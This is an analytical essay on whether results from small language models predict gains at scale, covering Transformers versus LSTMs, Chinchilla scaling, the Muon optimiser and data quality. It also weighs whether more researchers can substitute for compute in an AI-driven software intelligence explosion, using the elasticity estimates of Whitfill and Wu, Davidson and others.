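Failed trials are affordable if researchers can run them on small models. Much of the dispute over cost therefore depends on whether results from small models hold for large ones. If a method that helps a model with 10 million parameters also helps one with 100 billion, a university group can find it. If not, somebody has to pay for tests near full size.

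People who train large models complain that many methods don't carry over from small ones. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, described software innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", a remark Anson Ho quotes in Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's report on training a reasoning model, also reports that gains often diminish as the compute budget grows. Other methods, called scale-dependent, have a compute-equivalent gain that grows with the size of the training run, so a small test can make them look like minor improvements.

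### Changing one part of a small Transformer

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 published results and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight to nine months since 2012. Gundlach and colleagues, an MIT-led group, estimated that it fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 and tried to find out which methods had produced the reduction.

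They began with ablations on a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. For each change they retuned the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
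| Using the optimiser AdamW instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67 |
| Encoding word order by rotation instead of by adding fixed waves | 1.44 |
| Using the activation function SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Using a simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Changing how the learning rate falls during training | Under 1.05 |

Most of these gains are small, and they overlap. Multiplying the gains from four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but a Transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. The gap was about as wide when the group included the switch to Transformers from earlier networks, with a predicted gain of 21.7-fold and a measured gain of 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the other parts don't suit the engine. Removing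 one component from a modern recipe likewise exaggerates its contribution.

The size of the overlap depends on how it is measured. Lines fitted through models of many sizes give 1.33, while individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

Small models can't account for the historical record, even with generous allowances for what the group did not test. Multiplying 7.9 by published estimates for better data (3), better ways of splitting text (1.6) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token (2), gives about 76, or 1/290 of the historical 22,000.

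### A gain that grows with compute

The group's explanation is that the largest gain increases with compute. Before Transformers, the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which keeps a running memory of what it has read. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text. To the best results of each they fitted the kind of curve that Reflection AI uses for its baseline, with the lowest possible loss set at 1.9:

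L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α, or slope, determines how fast extra compute lowers the loss. It came out at 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

Because the slopes differ, the compute-equivalent gain depends on the target loss. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach the lower loss of 4.4. For both networks to reach the same loss, the LSTM's compute must grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. The gain is the ratio of the two, so it grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

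By contrast, removing the four changes made since 2017 left the Transformer's slope almost the same, at 0.089, so their benefit stays roughly constant at any size.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, a later change in scaling rules gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives 2.6-fold, including an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which gives the first two changes, both of which depend on scale, 88 per cent of the total.

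If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was the growing benefit of one old discovery, the Transformer. As developers used more compute, its lead over the LSTM widened without further inventions. The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. As budgets grow, mixture-of-experts Transformers gain about 63 per cent a year against LSTMs, but nothing against ordinary Transformers after the initial doubling. Someone limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would have seen perhaps a 20-fold gain over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

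### From Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling

The 3.7-fold gain comes from dividing the same compute differently. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model: parameters should grow as compute to the power 0.73 and text as compute to the power 0.27. The Chinchilla rule of equal growth comes from this formula for the loss:

L = 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28 + 1.69

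where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The first term is the loss due to a model that is too small, and the second is the loss due to too little text.

With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The first term of the loss is then only 0.09, the second is 0.43, and the loss is 2.22. With the same compute, the Chinchilla rule gives about 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, and the loss falls to 2.12. A developer using the Chinchilla rule could have reached 2.22 with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 3.7 times less compute.

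At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the same formulas give almost identical losses for the two rules. A test at that size would not have revealed the gain, which would only have become obvious in runs about a thousand times larger. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows which developers followed the Kaplan rule, so the 3.7 is the estimated gain from switching for a developer who had followed it.

Whether the Chinchilla study was worth its $197,000 of compute depends on the size of the models a developer intends to train. For a training run of 10²³ FLOP, the study's corrected scaling rule saves about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, or $160,000, so two runs would pay for the study. For a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, the rule saves less than a fifth of the compute, and a developer would need almost 6,000 runs to recover the cost.

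The study may not have needed to be so large, though, because small models were only part of the reason for Kaplan's error. Later researchers also traced it to not counting the parameters in the table that converts tokens into numbers, and to using the same warm-up length for every run. Careful researchers could have avoided both mistakes without more chips.

### Methods that make small models worse

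Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied whether the benefits of individual methods depend on scale. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but has little effect or even hurts at low compute. They sorted well-known methods by reading the literature, then tested some of them on two versions of a small GPT-2-style model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size program needs to converge.

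| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

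Multi-query attention is their clearest example. A Transformer compares tokens through several parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values. In multi-query attention, all heads share one set of keys and values, so a finished model has to keep less data about earlier tokens in memory. In the original 2019 tests, this made no real difference to training speed and slightly worsened predictions, but it cut the time to produce a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Developers adopted the method slowly because few people cared about memory when models were small. Large models such as Google's PaLM later used it.

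The experiment supports the classification less well than the history does. Multi-query attention's reported gain rose with model size but never beat the baseline, and the test didn't measure its real benefit, which is in running models. The "independent" methods lost almost half of their combined gain when the model only doubled in size, so they look more like the fading methods that Microsoft's engineers describe. Two of the reported gains, 0.93 for multi-query attention and 0.96 for sparse attention, also conflict with the paper's definition, under which both should be at least 1 because both methods reached lower losses than the baseline in the larger model (3.535 and 3.418 against 3.542).

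Their wider claim, that the most valuable methods are compute-dependent, therefore rests mostly on the literature, especially on the Transformer. Josephson, one of the researchers, notes that nearly all the compute-dependent advances they could find were the Transformer and methods derived from it. One discovery and its derivatives are too little evidence for a general theory of how discovery works.

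### Muon

Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, has been used in small training runs and in some of the largest. Jordan also founded the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips.

Optimisers keep a running average of recent changes to each matrix of parameters. That average usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones, so training concentrates on the strong ones. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong by repeatedly applying a polynomial to the strength x of each:

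x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A direction with strength 0.1 goes to 0.34 and then 0.99, while one with strength 0.9 goes to 0.82 and then 0.95. This nearly eliminates the ninefold difference without the slow calculation needed to find the directions explicitly.

In the speedrun, training with Muon was 35 per cent faster than with AdamW, according to the PyTorch project. At 1.5 billion parameters it was about 25 per cent faster. Nobody then knew whether Muon would work on models with billions of parameters trained on trillions of tokens.

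In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot (2025) found that the original Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew and trained on more text. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount for that size. The original Muon started faster than AdamW, but some parameters then grew so large that progress slowed. Jordan's version had left out weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, and adding it solved the problem.

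They found a second fault by algebra. The average size of Muon's changes to a matrix is 1 ÷ √m, where m is the matrix's longer side. The changes are about 1/32 for a side of 1,024 but only 1/64 for a side of 4,096, so the parameters of wider models move too slowly. Multiplying each change by √m removes the effect. A third problem appeared only when the model was spread over many chips. Muon needs a whole matrix to calculate its update, but the usual ways of saving memory split it across chips, so the team wrote a new program to gather the pieces.

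With these changes, Liu and colleagues matched AdamW using about 52 per cent of the FLOP, a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency. They then trained Moonlight, a model with 3 billion active parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. This took about 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, or $190,000 of compute. The 800-million-parameter run that showed the need for weight decay would cost only about $900.

Other estimates of Muon's value are lower. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needed 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW, less than a 1.2-fold gain. The paper also showed that a known set of rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones still works with Muon. This lowers the cost of discovery because developers don't have to repeat the search for good settings at full size.

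Developers quickly adopted Muon for large models. PyTorch lists two Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5, among those trained with it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with a variant of Muon, and the loss never jumped suddenly. Microsoft used Muon for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

The speedrun correctly showed that Muon was worth pursuing, but the version that won would have done worse than hoped in a large run without changes. Fixing it took people who understood the method and had access to medium-sized runs, which Moonshot and many organisations much smaller than a frontier lab could easily afford.

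### Better data as a rival explanation

Better training data may also explain progress that small ablations miss. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of this progress to better training text, though he thinks that changes such as Muon have recently begun to contribute more. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho finds much of this persuasive. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and a tenfold gain each year would make the later recipe about a million times more efficient. Their architectures don't differ nearly that much, but their data does, since developers moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, some of it written by other models.

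Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations at budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the loss depends on the text, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of progress brought a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model recipes.

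Those two figures multiply to 44, but changing both together gave a gain of about 15-fold, based on their estimate of 1.57-fold a year. The gains from improving data and models overlap, as did those from the changes to the small Transformer.

This result conflicts with that of Gundlach and colleagues less than it seems to. The 2019 recipe already used a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which produced most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. They ran no experiments on data. Their reconstruction falls short of the historical 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data could account for most or all of that gap.

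Gains from better data may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large models can train on plenty of poor text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to train on many times. Patel and Han add that the model recipes may have helped mainly by keeping large runs from breaking down, which a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) refers to a paper that found it is best not to filter at all when there is enough compute. A cheap data experiment could therefore be accurate for small models but misleading for the ones that matter commercially.

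### How far the lines can be trusted

The largest runs in the LSTM comparison used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the conclusions are about models trained with about 13,000 times as much. An earlier version of the study went as far as 10²³, which Ho, in the Epoch AI essay, calls "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". A small error in a slope produces a very large error in the estimated gain over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if the difference between the two slopes were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the lines still matching the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold instead of 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the reconstructed progress throughout that range, so the ranking of the changes is more certain than the size of their gains.

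The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. The group concedes that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's slope. The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs is probably too low. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, both growing with compute. If the factor is too low, the reconstruction understates the role of scale dependence.

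Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as harder to use. Their own experiment is evidence against the claim about discovery. They detected the Transformer's steeper slope with models under 30 million parameters, and their final runs took three days on eight V100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,150 at $2 per chip-hour. With a single small model they would have seen a 7.9-fold gain, but by training many sizes they also saw that the gain was growing, which a researcher needs to know to decide whether a method deserves a larger test.

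There are good reasons not to rely on this too heavily. The group knew in advance which two networks to compare and had years of other people's advice on how to train one of them. Kaplan's team also fitted slopes to small models, and their rule misled other developers for about two years. Some effects don't appear as a slope. Models trained with Muon developed overly large parameters only after long training, and a method that relieves a memory shortage shows no benefit until memory runs short.

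Reinforcement learning may have a threshold of this kind, because it can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. Suppose a small model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts and a larger one once in 20. With 64 attempts at a problem, the small model has about a 6 per cent chance of at least one success to learn from, and the large one has a 96 per cent chance. A test on the small model would suggest that the method is useless. Forethought thinks post-training methods probably do depend on scale but finds no conclusive evidence, partly because there is no agreed way to measure the ability to generalise that makes reinforcement learning valuable.

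Poor tuning can mislead researchers at any model size. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a variant of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. The variant had a gain of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings, but only 1.03 after Xin tuned each version separately. The remaining advantage grew steadily as the model went from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, though the trend has only three points and Xin doesn't extend it further. Xin did all 81 runs on one T4, an old and slow chip, so even tiny models can show a trend with size if the comparison is fair. *Puro-2B* (2026), a low-budget project, tested another Muon variant on five models of 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters. It found a gain of 1.19 and openly assumes that the gain holds for larger runs.

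Companies with more compute test methods on larger models before they commit. Microsoft AI uses a "scaling ladder" of eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters, and compares curves across sizes instead of single models. It trains on 100 to 200 tokens per parameter to test most architecture changes. At 100 tokens per parameter, testing one change would cost about $71,000 on the six smaller sizes and about $2 million on all eight. The cost of discovery therefore depends heavily on how large a model a developer has to test before the conclusion stops changing.

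Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written on how fast AI could improve itself, argues that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments and points out that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that leading labs now run their "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects and far more than most outsiders have. Both may be right, in which case discovery takes much less compute than a final training run but more than a typical university group can get.

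### An experiment that would settle it

Ho and Patel and Han both want someone to repeat these studies at larger scale. The most informative version would test forecasts. Researchers would choose perhaps 20 methods covering architecture, optimisers and data, including some that developers had adopted and some they had dropped. They would test each method on small models of increasing size, up to about 10²⁰ FLOP, tuning the method and the baseline equally at every size, and publish a forecast of its gain at 10²³ FLOP. Then they would test all 20 at that size and compare the results with the forecasts.

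If forecasts from small models ranked the methods correctly, small teams could find most of the important methods and leave the final check on large models to others. If several methods failed on small models but succeeded on large ones, the biggest companies would have an advantage that more careful small experiments would not remove.

A run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $187,000 at $2 a chip-hour. Testing twenty methods and a baseline at three settings each would cost about $12 million. That is more than academic groups can usually raise, but only about 0.25% of what OpenAI spent in 2024 on development compute outside its final runs.

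Companies' existing records can reveal methods that look good on small models but do worse on large ones. Reflection AI, for example, compares its larger runs with forecasts from smaller ones. These records can't reveal methods that look bad on small models but would do better on large ones, because nobody spends $187,000 on an idea that has just failed a cheap test.

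## Whether more researchers can make up for less compute

A lab without enough chips to test its ideas at large scale could hire more researchers to get more out of each experiment. How much this can help matters to any company or country short of chips. It also matters for forecasts of AI progress, because AI systems now do part of the research, and a lab can copy software much faster than factories can make chips.

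### The research production function

Economists study this with a production function, a formula that relates what goes into an activity to what comes out. Most people in this debate start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, adapted it to AI labs:

yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

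A is the quality of a lab's algorithms, so doubling A halves the compute needed for a given performance. F is research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the rate of improvement. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step, and θ converts the units.

Effort combines experiment compute, K, with labour, L:

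F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose a lab has one unit of compute and one of labour, weighted equally, so that its research effort is 1. It then expands its labour to 100 units but buys no chips. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 0, effort equals the smaller of the two inputs and stays at 1, because the new researchers have no compute for their experiments. If σ is 1, effort is √(1 × 100), or 10. If σ is 2, effort is (½ × √1 + ½ × √100)², or about 30.

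| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 5.9 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ) is below 1, hiring more researchers while compute stays fixed can raise research effort only up to a limit. That limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1, so small differences in σ near 1 matter a great deal.

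### What four labs bought

Nobody can observe σ directly, but a company's purchases give clues. When pay rises relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher, and σ determines how much more:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If w/r doubles and companies respond by doubling the compute per researcher, σ is 1. If they don't change the compute per researcher, σ is 0.

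Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. However, the years they list for the four companies add up to only 25. Their headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Some wages come from financial statements and the rest from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They based the price of compute on cloud rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

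The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. At that value, companies use about six times as much compute per employee when pay doubles relative to the price of compute, so the two inputs are strong substitutes.

But models have grown enormously since 2014, and a test that was informative then may be far too small now. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

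E = x × K ÷ T

T is the compute the lab uses to train its models, and x adjusts for learning from smaller tests. For example, x is 1,000 if a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, an elasticity of zero means that extra researchers add nothing without extra frontier experiments.

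The estimates differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to researchers' pay. Compute became much cheaper, and labs used far more of it per researcher, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. Experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive, and labs seem to have kept running them anyway, as they would if compute and researchers were complements.

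The frontier estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in all of Whitfill and Wu's checks. The direct estimate was less stable, falling to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call all the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and so implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling is about 270 times the original effort, which is too high to matter for most purposes.

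### A fixed third

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year. They based this on a report by the news outlet The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

In the frontier version, this assumption produces much of the result. If K is always T ÷ 3, then E is always x ÷ 3, which has OpenAI running the same number of near-frontier experiments in 2016 as in 2024, even though the cost of each one rose sharply. Labs therefore appear to buy the same number whatever the price, which is how complements behave, but the assumption fixed that number. Training compute also ends up on both sides of the equation, leaving only headcount to explain. This partly accounts for why the fit looks so good, at 98 per cent of the variation. Whitfill and Wu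 admit in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot.

Newer figures are far from a third. In the company accounts that Denain and Cheryl Wu compared, other development compute cost three to nine times as much as final runs.

These figures are consistent with The Information's because the categories differ. OpenAI's accounts listed "research" and "training" separately, and the training line evidently included many runs that never became products. Denain and Wu separated the final runs of released models from everything else, including synthetic data. This difference is a problem for Whitfill and Wu, who applied a ratio from the accounts to the compute of published models. A third of the $480 million that OpenAI's final runs cost would be $160 million, but OpenAI recorded $1 billion for research compute alone that year.

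An error of this kind would not matter if it were the same every year, because the regression depends only on changes. The limited evidence suggests it may have varied. At the Allen Institute, the ratio of development to training rose more than sixfold between the earlier OLMo models and Olmo 3. If the ratio at frontier labs also changed, the number of frontier experiments was not constant, and the −0.10 is weak evidence of how labs respond to prices. The direct estimate would also be wrong, and it would be too low if labs shifted toward experiments as compute got cheaper.

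### The case for a compute bottleneck

Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding the start-up Mechanize, don't think this is plausible, according to the description of their podcast interview with Patel, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

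In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Epoch AI argued that if insight and experiments are complements, an acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used 0.7, economists' estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, it argued, an explosion would end before algorithms became even ten times more efficient. According to the table above, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would then multiply research effort by only five.

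*How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, published by Inference Magazine, argues that experiment compute, not researchers, limits the labs. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would run about five times faster with ten times the compute. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, this implies that 1 per cent more compute brings about 0.7 per cent more speed. If doubling both compute and researchers doubled the speed, the exponent for researchers would be 0.3, and ten times the researchers would only double the speed. This is one person's guess, and at best it describes small changes from the current mix of compute and researchers.

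Josephson reaches a similar conclusion from past methods. If it took large amounts of compute to show that the most important ones worked, AI researchers would need large amounts too.

### Davidson's reply

Economists' estimates of the elasticity in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap AI progress at somewhere between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, because unlimited brilliant researchers could come up with better ideas, learn from smaller experiments, stop failing experiments early and optimise every part of the software. Manufacturing has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so estimates from it probably exaggerate the bottleneck.

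In the factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital also varies only by a factor of about two, whereas automated research would raise it by a factor of many thousands. The studies measure the effect of more workers, but not of better or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that a lab whose whole staff matched its best employee would progress six times faster than one staffed entirely by median employees. Elasticities also tend to be higher over long periods, because companies reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

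Davidson's other main argument is that research needs experiments, and compute is only the means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

Whitfill and Wu answer this with their frontier version, in which the lab uses the same improvement in its next big model. Near-frontier tests then become more demanding too, and the number the lab can run doesn't change. Davidson again replies that smaller tests may be enough. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which leaves room for fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet progress hasn't slowed.

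That last point is weaker than it looks, because a lab could have made its experiments larger as its final runs grew while keeping the number of experiments steady, and published estimates of algorithmic progress are too rough to reveal a moderate slowdown. Whether tests must be near the frontier depends on how well results from small models carry over to larger ones, and the evidence on that is mixed.

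The labs' budgets are more of a problem for Epoch AI's figure, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the forum version of Davidson's post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* If the elasticity is low, a company should spend a shrinking share of its budget on compute as chips get cheaper. Suppose wages are constant and performance per dollar rises 1.3-fold a year (Barnett's figure), or about 14-fold in a decade. With σ at 0.7, spending on compute relative to staff should then fall by more than half over that decade. Frontier labs instead spend more on chips than on people.

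Those who argue that compute is a bottleneck can still defend their view by counting frontier experiments instead of compute. These experiments became more expensive, so labs would have to spend more just to run the same number. But this defense needs evidence that research requires experiments of that size, and the fixed third is not evidence of that.

Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would let an explosion start but perhaps stop it later. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, with no new chips, at 10 to 40 per cent. Forethought labels the work a rough research note, and the probability range is a judgement, not a calculation.

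### Compute for training, experiments and AI researchers

The argument so far treats labour and compute as separate purchases. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a lab that wants more of these systems may have to take chips from its experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate training compute, which produces the model, from experiment compute and from inference compute, which runs the finished model as a researcher. A shortage of any of these could slow progress. They also allow for a loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, so compute would not stay fixed for long.

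A shortage of training compute could hold back even a lab with an endless supply of new methods. In the group's extreme example, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, ability equals T × A until A reaches T, and stays at T × T however much A improves after that. With T at 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100, but improving it further to 1,000 leaves ability at 100. The lab would need more training compute to benefit from the additional methods it had discovered.

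Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. If each point made research 15 per cent more productive, 0.065 points would add about 1 per cent to research effort. Assuming that 1 per cent more effort yields 1 per cent more efficiency, the original gain would lead to another of about the same size.

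They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity from AI, and the company's models gained 16 points over the same period, so each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), or 1.09. The group thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each point has been rising. If experiments become the bottleneck, how quickly the effect fades would depend on how easily labour can replace experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the existing findings on this inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), two of the group say that the evidence for any of the bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

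*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) concentrates on inference compute. It models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, only some of which AI can do. The tasks left to humans limit how much AI labour can raise research effort, but this limit rises quickly as AI takes over more of the work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research effort at most 5.9-fold if AI can do half of the tasks, but about 370-fold if it can do nine tenths.

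An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Knowing the elasticity exactly would remove only 2 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. Compute bottlenecks could still matter, because the model leaves out experiment compute and Tadepalli tried only elasticities between 0 and 0.83.

### What follows for forecasts

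Forethought has simulated an AI company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster. If speed and numbers count equally, that is 900 times the labour. Assuming equal weights on labour and compute, fixed experiment compute and no duplicated work, progress at first speeds up 4.5-fold if σ is 0.7, 10-fold if it is 0.83 and 30-fold if it is 1. Whitfill and Wu's direct estimate of σ gives a speed-up of about 300-fold, and their frontier estimate gives none. Forecasts of how much AI researchers will accelerate AI progress therefore depend on σ, which nobody has measured well, and should be worked out for several values of it.

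The elasticity σ also affects whether one speed-up can lead to further speed-ups. Whitfill and Wu show that, with compute fixed and σ below 1, algorithms improve explosively only if φ is above 1. But then even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible. An elasticity above 1 makes an explosion possible but does not guarantee it.

### A trial with random budgets

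Company records can't easily show whether more researchers can make up for less compute, because the labs with the most chips also attract the best people. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly giving some teams more compute, some more people and some both, so that better teams would be no more likely to get more chips. Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute.

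In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still hoped AI companies would run such a trial, though they noted it would be expensive. At the earlier estimate of about $420,000 for the staff of a typical published project, forty teams would cost nearly $17 million, excluding chips.

The group suggests two cheaper substitutes. One is to replace the human researchers with AI agents, which would also be closer to what the forecasts are about. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

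Doubling the number of researchers would reveal little about the elasticity, though. With equal weights, twice the researchers on the same compute raise effort 1.38-fold if σ is 0.7 and 1.47-fold if it is 2.58. Neither a survey nor a trial of reasonable size could reliably detect that 6 per cent gap. Cutting a team's compute to a hundredth would produce a much larger difference, leaving 4 per cent of its effort if σ is 0.7 and 35 per cent if it is 2.58. A useful trial would therefore have to vary compute budgets enormously, which it could do mostly by giving some teams less.

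As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a trial of this kind. A frontier lab could run one most easily, because it already divides its chips among teams and would only have to assign some of them at random.

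## Whether each further improvement costs more than the last

If researchers find the easy methods first, a lab has to spend more on each new one to keep improving at the same rate. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found this pattern in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, but by the end they needed 18 times as many researchers.

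Barnett found that the compute behind each new training method grew 2.5-fold a year. This may not mean that new methods need more compute, because people with more chips tend to use them whether or not a method requires it. A fairer test compares all research inputs with the resulting progress.

### Returns to research

Economists measure returns to research as the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Returns were therefore about 5.

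In Jones's formula, where A is the quality of the algorithms and F is research effort, A grows each year by a proportion g:

g = θ × A^(φ−1) × F^λ

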